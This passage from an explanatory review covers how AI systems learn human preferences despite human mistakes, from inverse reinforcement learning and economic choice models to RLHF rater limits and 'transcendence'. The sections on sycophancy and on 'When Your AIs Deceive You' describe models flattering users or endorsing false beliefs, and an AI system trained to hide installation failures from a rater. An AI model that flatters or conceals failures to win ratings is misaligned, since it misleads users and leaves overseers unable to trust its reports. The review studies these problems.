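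This assumption is not enough, because negating both the planner and the reward still leaves the behaviour unchanged on every map. The learner needs a second assumption, and Shah and colleagues tried two. One is that the learner knows the teacher's reward in some tasks, which allows the two-step method. The other is that the teacher is close to optimal. The learner then first trains the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, uses it to make a first guess at the teacher's rewards, and adjusts the network and the rewards together from there.

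### What the learned planners earned

The experiment used simulated teachers on grids of 14 by 14 squares, with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One teacher planned perfectly. The other five were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that underestimated the chance of slipping sideways, and one that overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

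For each teacher, the learner received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 demonstrations came with their rewards, and the learner had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues had a perfect planner act on it and measured the fraction of the maximum true reward the planner earned. They compared the learned planners with the same network trained to imitate either a perfect planner or a Boltzmann planner and then left unchanged.

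The last column of the table gives their overall averages. The other two average their results separately for teachers with and without noise.

| How the learner got its planner | Six teachers without noise | Six noisy teachers | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed a perfect planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann planner | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
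| Learned it from a near-optimal starting point | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

Both learned planners did better on average than either fixed assumption. But for teachers without noise, assuming the teacher was perfect worked just as well, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a learner can do well in this task as long as the teacher eventually reaches the best square. The learner can then identify that square, go there and stay.

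The planner with the near-optimal starting point performed about as well as whichever fixed assumption suited the teacher. Most of its advantage therefore came from finding out whether the teacher was noisy, which is much easier than finding a systematic bias. The version with known rewards gave the clearest sign that a network had learned a bias. For the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, it earned more than 98% of the maximum, compared with 77% and 75% under the Boltzmann assumption.

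The network also reduced performance because it only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the learner earned 98.1% of the maximum for a perfect teacher, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact planner also beat both learned ones for every noise-free biased teacher, even though it did not account for their biases. It failed badly for some of the noisy teachers, earning less than 9% for two of them, which brought its average down to 71.9%.

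Shah and colleagues concluded that learners would need a middle ground between learning a teacher's biases purely from data and assuming they are known, at least until networks became better at planning. Their study used no human teachers, and it is hard to imagine a person supplying 8,000 complete policies.

### Better predictions and worse knowledge of goals

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues report how well each method predicted the teacher's actions on new grids, with the rewards in the same places but the walls moved. They also include a version that adjusted the network and the rewards together from scratch, without the near-optimal starting point. These are the results for the perfect teacher:

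| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learned from a near-optimal starting point | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |

For all twelve teachers, the version that started from scratch predicted actions best but earned almost no reward. Its predictions stayed accurate when the walls moved, so it had not just memorised the demonstrations.

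The likely explanation is that the network and the inferred reward only had to fit each other. The network could have learned that the teacher goes toward low numbers, or some other relationship between the numbers and where the teacher would go. Its predictions would still be right, because the numbers were fitted to that same network. But a perfect planner always treats higher numbers as better, so it heads for the wrong squares.

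The exact planner had the opposite problem. Several actions are often equally good, so even with the correct goal, a learner may fail to predict which one the teacher will pick. A network can learn that a teacher tends to go up before going right, which improves its predictions but is irrelevant to what the teacher wants.

Christiano argued that predictive accuracy leads only to mimicry. Of these four methods, the one that made the most accurate predictions learned the least about the teacher's goals.

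Later researchers tried learning less than a whole planner. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a learner that fits only β before it infers the reward. This helped with some simulated biases, but a single number could not always capture a systematic bias. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) models people in a way that allows for recurring errors, and its model predicted human behaviour better than the Boltzmann formula did. The paper argues that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the reward when it is unknown. This test is useful for ruling out models, but the grid results show that a model can predict well and still fail. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives more reason for optimism. It reports that more accurate models of people tend to give more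 accurate rewards, including with real demonstrations.

### When economists can recover preferences and beliefs

Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices have studied the same problem since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. They usually assume that people plan well given their beliefs, and then ask what else they must assume for the data to fit only one set of preferences. Rawat and Rust explain the difficulty by counting unknowns. If a person has two options in each of ten situations, ten probabilities describe the person's policy. Those ten probabilities can't determine the 201 unknown numbers behind them, which are 20 rewards, a discount rate and 180 numbers for the person's beliefs about what each action leads to.

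Economists usually remove most of the unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate those beliefs by observing what happens after each action. This assumption rules out false beliefs, so an economist who relies on it would misread someone who walks to a closed café thinking it is open. Many economists also assume the discount rate, although Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that it can be estimated under certain restrictions on the rewards.

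That leaves 20 rewards and ten probabilities. If the economist knows the reward for one action (the anchor) in each situation, ten unknown rewards remain, and the data determine all of them. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction online. The researchers used giving up on the story as the anchor and set the reward for it, and for everything after it, at 0.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 73% of readers who reach the last chapter read it, and 60% of those who reach the second-last chapter read that one. With β at 1, the odds imply that reading the last chapter is worth 1 more than giving up. Reading the second-last chapter is worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, but this includes the chance to read the ending. In these models, reaching the last chapter is worth ln(e¹ + e⁰), or about 1.3, which a discount of 10% per chapter reduces to about 1.2. The second-last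 chapter itself must therefore have a reward of about −0.8, meaning that people don't enjoy it but read it to get to the end.

The answer depends on the anchor. If giving up actually has a reward of −1, because readers keep wondering what happened, the same choices imply that the last chapter has a reward of 0. Both versions fit every choice perfectly, but in one readers enjoy the ending and in the other they only want to stop wondering. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can also produce wrong predictions of what people would do in new circumstances.

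Economists also interpret the Boltzmann formula differently. In their models, a person always takes the best option, and the choices look random only because the person knows things the observer doesn't. Someone who skips a good chapter may have had a headache, but many machine-learning methods would treat the choice as a mistake. The two interpretations can lead to identical probabilities, so behaviour doesn't show which is right. An assistant that corrected every apparent mistake would sometimes override a choice made for a good reason.

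### Dropping the assumption of accurate beliefs

Under some conditions, economists can recover preferences without assuming that beliefs are accurate. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of how economists model competing companies, describes a method that relies on a variable that affects what a company expects its rival to do but doesn't directly affect the company's own profits. Any response the company makes to a change in this variable must therefore come from its beliefs. If the economist also knows the company's beliefs at two values of the variable, the data determine both its beliefs and its profits everywhere else. Researchers who used this method found that Burger King had biased beliefs. If they had assumed its beliefs were accurate, they would have considerably underestimated the effect of competition.

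The same survey describes work by An, Hu and Xiao on single decision makers. If a person's decisions have a known end date, and the rewards and perceived effects of actions stay the same over time, then how their behaviour changes as the end approaches can reveal their beliefs. Where there is no end date, An, Hu and Xiao assume that the person has accurate beliefs about at least one part of the situation.

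*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) does something similar for people who find attention costly. In the simplest case, an economist can recover the cost of attention and part of the person's preferences even if the person's beliefs are wrong and the economist doesn't know them. Without knowing those beliefs, the economist can recover only some features of the remaining preferences.

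These results replace one assumption with another that may be easier to defend. For example, it is more plausible that a rival's costs don't directly affect Burger King's profits than that Burger King is never wrong about its rival. But the companies and people in these models still choose well given their beliefs. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on people who can't find the best option, or on how to tell this inability apart from irrational beliefs.

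Experiments can test some of the assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin, who estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment changed behaviour in the treatment group. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because a model that did not separate preferences from circumstances would probably have failed when the circumstances changed.

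Few large models have faced such a test. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route choice for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) caution in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel research, that matching the routes people take is different from recovering their preferences. A flexible reward function can absorb anything that affects the recorded routes, including road closures and errors in the location data. If drivers avoid a bridge because they don't know it exists, the model may attribute this to dislike and wrongly predict that they would keep avoiding it after someone put up a sign. Tran and colleagues found little evidence on how well such models predict the effects of real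 changes, such as a new toll.

### What a very accurate predictor adds

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a general predictor of human choices, at least in laboratory experiments. The researchers trained an existing language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. The experiments include gambling tasks, memory tests and games in which people learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward.

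Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. It did better than those models in all but one experiment, and also when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a task with two.

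Critics questioned whether Centaur was responding to the tasks. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a test that replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in a person's earlier choices, such as a habit of repeating the last answer.

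Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more widely by training similar models and removing information from 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When Oh and Gobet also hid what people had seen and the results they got, the predictions became worse than guessing. So these models use the content of the task, although on a few tasks the earlier choices alone are enough.

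A model can do all of this without representing what anyone wants. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They point out that a theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, whereas Centaur could probably fit data from people whose memories worked that way just as well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that producing the same answers as people doesn't show that a model reaches them in the same way. Centaur also doesn't mark which of the choices it predicts are mistakes.

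A good predictor can still help find the pattern of people's mistakes, because it shows how much of their behaviour is systematic. Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could predict choices in familiar experiments as well as one with 70 billion. They take this as a sign that the models are close to a ceiling, beyond which the remaining variation is random, though they can't rule out a limit in the training method. If a simple theory of human choice predicts much worse than the ceiling, it has missed something systematic, but the ceiling doesn't show whether that is a bias or a preference.

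Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to study an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices fairly well, but Centaur did much better. In the choices that only Centaur had predicted, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A new rule that weighs both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability matched Centaur's accuracy and, unlike Centaur, is simple enough to understand.

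Siding with that expert is a mistake in some cases and not in others. Suppose the four experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, independently of each other. If the best expert prefers one product and the two weakest prefer the other, the best expert's opinion favors the first product by 9 to 1, and the other two opinions together favor the second by 3.5 to 1, so following the best expert is correct. If the second- and third-best experts disagree with the best one, their combined odds are about 9.3 to 1, so following the best expert is a slight mistake. To calculate this, we need to know how reliable the experts are and assume that people want the better product, and we can't get either from the predictor.

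Laboratory experiments often supply such a goal, because the researchers tell people to earn as many points as they can. Records like Centaur's could therefore supply the tasks with known rewards that Shah and colleagues' method requires, if the participants wanted the points and were not just trying to finish quickly. A learner would also have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes at home as in the laboratory. Prediction gets much harder even in new laboratory experiments. In familiar experiments, all 14 of Oh and Gobet's trained models did better than the best language model without this training, but only three did in 18 new experiments.

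## How do the limits of human raters enter AI systems trained on their judgements?

Most chatbots learn what people want from a much thinner record than a laboratory experiment, namely which of two answers a person preferred. Developers use such records for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers. People called raters then read a prompt (a user's message) and two answers to it, and pick the better one. Next, the developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices:

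P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a probability. It is the Boltzmann formula for two options, usually with the same β for every rater and comparison. The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores and penalize it for drifting too far from the starting model.

A rater's limitations become part of the reward when the reward model is fitted, because the model is trained only to predict raters' choices. If raters read only the first paragraph of each answer, the model's scores will depend on first paragraphs.

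The final step can then make a small error much larger. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider two answers that would normally split raters evenly, until the raters' condition shifts the split to 53–47. The fitted scores then differ by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ is 0.1, that factor is about 3.3, so a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the favoured one 77% of the time afterwards.

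### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some ratings may not express a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave what looked like random answers. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that non-attitudes are common in RLHF data, especially where raters have to judge values.

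Ghafouri and colleagues looked at two datasets in which people gave scores on a 100-point scale. In one of them, PRISM, a rater saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's greeting in return, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, because the content gave nobody much reason to prefer anything. Another 14 were judgements that raters seemed to have made up on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. (Whether such judgements count as preferences is disputed.) Four looked like misreadings, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, not all ratings.

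In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words. In about 17% of cases, a rater's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency therefore doesn't average out as random noise would. But the consistent raters were not necessarily right, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they have read carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

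RLHF mostly relies on comparisons between two answers, which may be easier than scoring one, but people's comparisons are not always stable either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

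### Close answers and hidden differences

A reward model treats an even split among raters as a sign that two answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can also occur when one answer is much better but the difference is hard to notice. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) are

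η + βΔ

Here Δ is how much better A would seem after careful study, and β is how much attention the rater gives to this comparison. The term η stands for habits unrelated to quality, such as picking the first answer or the longer one.

Suppose two answers about a medicine read equally well, but one contains a dangerous dose in its fourth paragraph. Δ is large, but if raters skim, β is close to 0 and they split almost evenly, so their labels contain almost no information about which answer is better. Collecting more labels helps only slowly, because the number required grows with 1/β². If Δ is 1 and there are no habits to allow for, Xing's bound implies that any method needs at least 4 labels to pick the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error when β is 1, at least 325 when β is 0.1, and more than 32,000 when β is 0.01.

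Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order, even when most raters judge each comparison correctly. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. B and C have the same layout, so raters can easily compare them, and 88% choose B. A has a different layout, which makes it harder to compare with either, so only 60% choose it over B and 60% over C. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores A about 1.0 point above C and B about 1.1 points above C, so it ranks B first. This happens because raters notice B's advantage over C more often than A's larger advantage over C.

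Analysing the labels alone cannot correct this. Xing shows that any set of rewards fits the observed choices if the learner is free to assume any habits and levels of attention for the raters, a result similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Uneven attention should lead raters to make choices that no single set of scores can reproduce. Xing looked for such choices in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds fit this pattern, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone. The difference is statistically significant but small, and pooling voters with different tastes could also cause it.

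### Tired raters and shared working conditions

A rater's attention also changes during the work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows three people from a group of 2,571 who each labelled 200 images. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse, passing only six of ten attention checks. The other two passed their checks even though their accuracy drifted over the session. The researchers picked these three because they drifted, so the cases show that drift happens but not how often. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Over time, their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and they agreed with each other less in the later batches.

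Fatigue that makes raters careless mostly weakens the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about strain that pushes many raters in the same direction. They suggest that people who spend their days reading about abuse or self-harm may come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If strain affects 20% of the labels and raises their chance of favouring the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, from 50% to 53% in the earlier example.

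Raters often work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same material, so their errors may be correlated. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide only about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. A quality check that looks for disagreement between raters would also miss the shift, since raters under the same strain would tend to agree.

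This is still a hypothesis, and its numbers are illustrative. Most of the evidence about psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. A company with the right records could test the hypothesis directly by checking whether a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Outsiders can only examine the finished models, where the extra comfort should appear in replies about grief or loneliness but not in replies to factual questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to start with 200 prompts and three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. That would test whether their measures of comforting language work, but it could not show that tired raters caused any extra comfort they found.

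### How much flattery comes from ratings

The most studied fault that researchers blame on ratings is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or endorse their mistaken beliefs. It is still widespread. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a range of models, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026, and every one gave more arguments for the user's position than against it. There has been no significant trend since 2024. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people in earlier experiments rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again, so ratings might be expected to teach a chatbot to flatter.

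In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on raters' choices makes sycophancy more common. They take a prompt that contains a false belief and compare answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it. If raters' choices fit the logistic formula and the final training step changes the model only slightly, the effect on endorsement depends on the average log-odds of choosing the endorsing answer, not on how often raters choose it. For example, if nine of ten endorsing answers each beat the same correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins 1% of the time, raters choose endorsement 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds are still slightly negative, so training will make endorsement less common.

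To see how often real reward models score endorsement above correction, the researchers generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual prompts and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made endorsement more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average score, and rarer on the others.

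Two later studies suggest that ratings are only part of the explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. The models learned first from general text, then from example answers, and then from preferences. Before the preference stage, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

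This doesn't rule out the raters' influence, because example answers can come from models already trained with RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote some of the example answers for Tülu 3, one of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested. If GPT-4o's raters favoured agreement, that preference could have reached Tülu 3 through these answers before its own preference training began.

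The other study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), looked at the ratings themselves. Because agreeing with a user is often right, it used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In three large datasets, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

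But the datasets differed sharply when users made invalid moral claims. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreement rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset for studying differences in values across five countries, it was −2.3, a slight preference for disagreement. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish whether the conjecture is right.

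### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

One possible remedy is to find the labels that reflect a bias and give them less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by setting β separately for each comparison. A language model acts as a detector. It reads the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

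β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply β falls. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with a D of 0.2 therefore has a β of about 0.998, and one with a D of 0.6 has a β of about 0.002, so in practice the formula either keeps a label or almost entirely discards it.

The experiments used questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to trigger biases. One is about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases. The larger, CogBias, has about 30,000 questions on 30 biases, and Horter and colleagues used 29 of those biases. They turned each question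 into a choice between the correct answer and the answer that fits the bias. They generated the labels themselves rather than collecting them from human raters, usually with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer.

The table shows how often the trained models answered CogBias questions correctly. The base model, before training on any of these labels, scored 42.4%.

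| Biased labels for each correct label | Fixed β | β set by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, with three biased labels for every unbiased one, the score was 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed or random values of β, though the test had only 21 questions. In a further BRU experiment, the score fell to 9.4% when the detector judged only whether a question was likely to trigger a bias, because this version gives a good answer to a tricky question as little weight as a bad one. Judging only whether the chosen answer showed a bias gave 54.6%, and combining the two judgements gave 50.2%.

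One correct label outweighs three biased ones whenever its β is more than three times that of each biased label. If every β is 1, the best fit puts the biased answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. If β is 1 for the correct label and 0.01 for each biased one, the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 4.2 points.

The same calculation shows the method's main weakness, which is that lowering β gives a biased label less weight but never turns it into evidence for the other answer. If all the raters share a bias, there are no correct labels to outweigh the biased ones, and the reward model will favour the biased answer however small β is, as happened with the smoker. Horter and colleagues always included some correct labels, and their results got worse as the share of those labels fell.

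Their method also depends on which answers the detector treats as rational. On CogBias, the detector identified the biased answer in 82% of pairs. Results improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that it identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. For each type of bias in CogBias, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples to check whether the detector tended to pick the unbiased answer as the biased one, and reversed its output if it did. Those labels are a direct normative assumption, since somebody had to decide which answers were mistakes.

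A detector that can usually pick out the biased answer could also supply the labels itself. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so their results don't show whether the human labels added anything. They expect even a weak detector to be useful, since strong models can sometimes outdo the weaker ones that label their training data. But *R-Align* (2026) gives some reason to be careful with such judges, reporting that language models often pick the answer people prefer but justify it with unsound reasoning. On one benchmark, the rate was 59% for one judge and 40% for another.

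Probability theory shows which answer to the Linda question is wrong, but no theorem shows whether a rater who prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one is making a mistake. If the detector classifies that preference as a bias, it replaces the rater's values with the ones built into it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where decades of experiments have found that people choose less rationally.

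### Raters who cannot see everything

Even a careful, unbiased rater can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that installs graphics drivers on a computer and then tries to install a second program that needs them. The rater sees only a log of messages. The system can add a command that suppresses error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed.

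When only the drivers appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the system stopped there or tried the second program and hid the failure. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The rater values stopping after the drivers at 1, a visible failure at −4, and a hidden one at −5, because the rater also dislikes concealment. The rater therefore values the short log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5), or −0.2.

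| What the system did | What the log shows | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed both | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Failed at the second program, error visible | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed at the second program, error hidden | One success | −5 | −0.2 |
| Stopped after the drivers | One success | 1 | −0.2 |

Hiding a failure lowers its true value by 1 but raises the rater's estimate by 3.8. With β at 1, the rater would prefer the log that hides the failure to the one that shows it about 98% of the time. If the second installation works half the time, attempting it openly is worth 3.5 on average. Attempting it with errors suppressed is worth 3, but the rater values it at 5.4, so RLHF will train the system to suppress errors. The incentive would disappear only if the rater, on seeing the short log, thought a hidden failure more than 83% likely.

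The rater has not reasoned badly, and 20% may have been a sensible estimate before training. That estimate becomes wrong because training produces a system that hides every failure. A bias detector run on the same log would have no basis for flagging the rater's choice.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, since the system gets a higher rating by making its work look better than it is. They call the opposite problem overjustification. For example, some programs print nothing when they install correctly. If the rater tends to assume that silence means nothing happened, RLHF can teach the system to produce a long log that proves its success, even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues prove that if a rater's limited view leads RLHF to choose behaviour worse than the best available, at least one of these two problems must be present. The proof assumes that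 a given situation always looks the same to the rater.

Something similar appears to happen in language models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. In one test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

Correctly modelling what the rater believed can change the conclusion a learner draws from a label, which lowering β cannot do. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

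Knowing what raters believe is not always enough to work out what they value. When the second program installs correctly, the log looks the same whether or not the system suppressed errors. The ratings depend only on the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function that places an enormous value on success with errors suppressed, and a correspondingly low value on success without, would produce the same ratings. More raters would not help, because they would all see the same log. Lang and colleagues suggest fully inspecting some cases, or letting raters ask the system about what they can't see, but nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure it answers truthfully.

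## Can a student outdo its teacher without modelling the mistakes?

To use a bias detector or a model of what raters believe, someone has to work out how teachers go wrong. A learner with several teachers can sometimes avoid this by comparing their answers. Suppose 11 teachers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 30% of them. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time, because six or more teachers rarely err on the same question. If all 11 make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

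Voting can also make things worse. If a question is so misleading that each teacher has a 70% chance of getting it wrong, the majority gets it wrong about 92% of the time. One example is the question about Linda the bank teller, which most people get wrong.

### A chess model that outplayed its sources

A model can take such a vote without anyone programming it to. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on game records from the chess website Lichess. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The models learned to predict the next character of a game record. Nobody gave them the rules, the board positions or the players' ratings.

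When such a model plays, it in effect assigns a probability to each possible move. Before choosing a move, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the model plays them at those rates at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the rates become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 0.001 the model almost always plays the first move.

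At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500. A player rated 1,500 should score more than 90% against someone rated 1,000. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared.

The proof explains why temperature matters. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates its teachers perfectly chooses each move as often as they do on average, so its expected result is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best teacher's. At a very low temperature, the model always plays the most popular move. Zhang and colleagues prove that it then beats every teacher exactly when the most popular moves, taken together, are better than the best teacher's. With the 11 teachers who err independently, a perfect imitator is right 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 92% of the time near 0.

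In chess, most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by an average of about 2 percentage points, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

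The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random errors explain the difference in play between ratings of 1,000 and 1,500, but not between 1,500 and 2,000. Stronger players' moves did vary less in positions that came up often, though these were mostly openings and endgames. It may also be that a small model that is never shown the board can't play much better than this, whatever its training data.

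A low temperature helps only if the best action is also the most common one. At a temperature near 0, a model imitating the smoker who accepts 73% of cigarettes would accept every one.

### Combining what different teachers know

Voting is only one way to learn more from a group than any member knows. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call it denoising and describe two others, selection and generalisation. They tested each by training language models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. The researchers knew every fact about this world, and the models could not have read about it before.

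In the denoising test, each expert was wrong about a random set of facts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. About 20 experts give the correct answer to each question, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most common one without a majority. If those 80 shared one misconception, the model would choose it over the correct answer because it would be four times as common.

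Selection can help even when people who don't know a subject share misconceptions about it, as long as they seldom write about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of encryption questions correctly, while a cryptographer answers 90% of encryption questions and 50% of legal questions correctly. Each averages 70% across the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the texts on their own subject, a model that imitates those texts will be right 82% of the time on both, even at a temperature of 1. If each writes half of the texts on both subjects, the model will be right only 70% of the time. In the experiments, accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to what they knew, and it came close to 100% with enough experts, although each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

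Generalisation means answering a question that no single expert could answer. One expert may know who wrote a book, and another may know where that writer was born. A model that learns both facts could work out where the book's author was born. This was much harder, and the model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guesses based on which words often occur together. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate step, such as the author's name.

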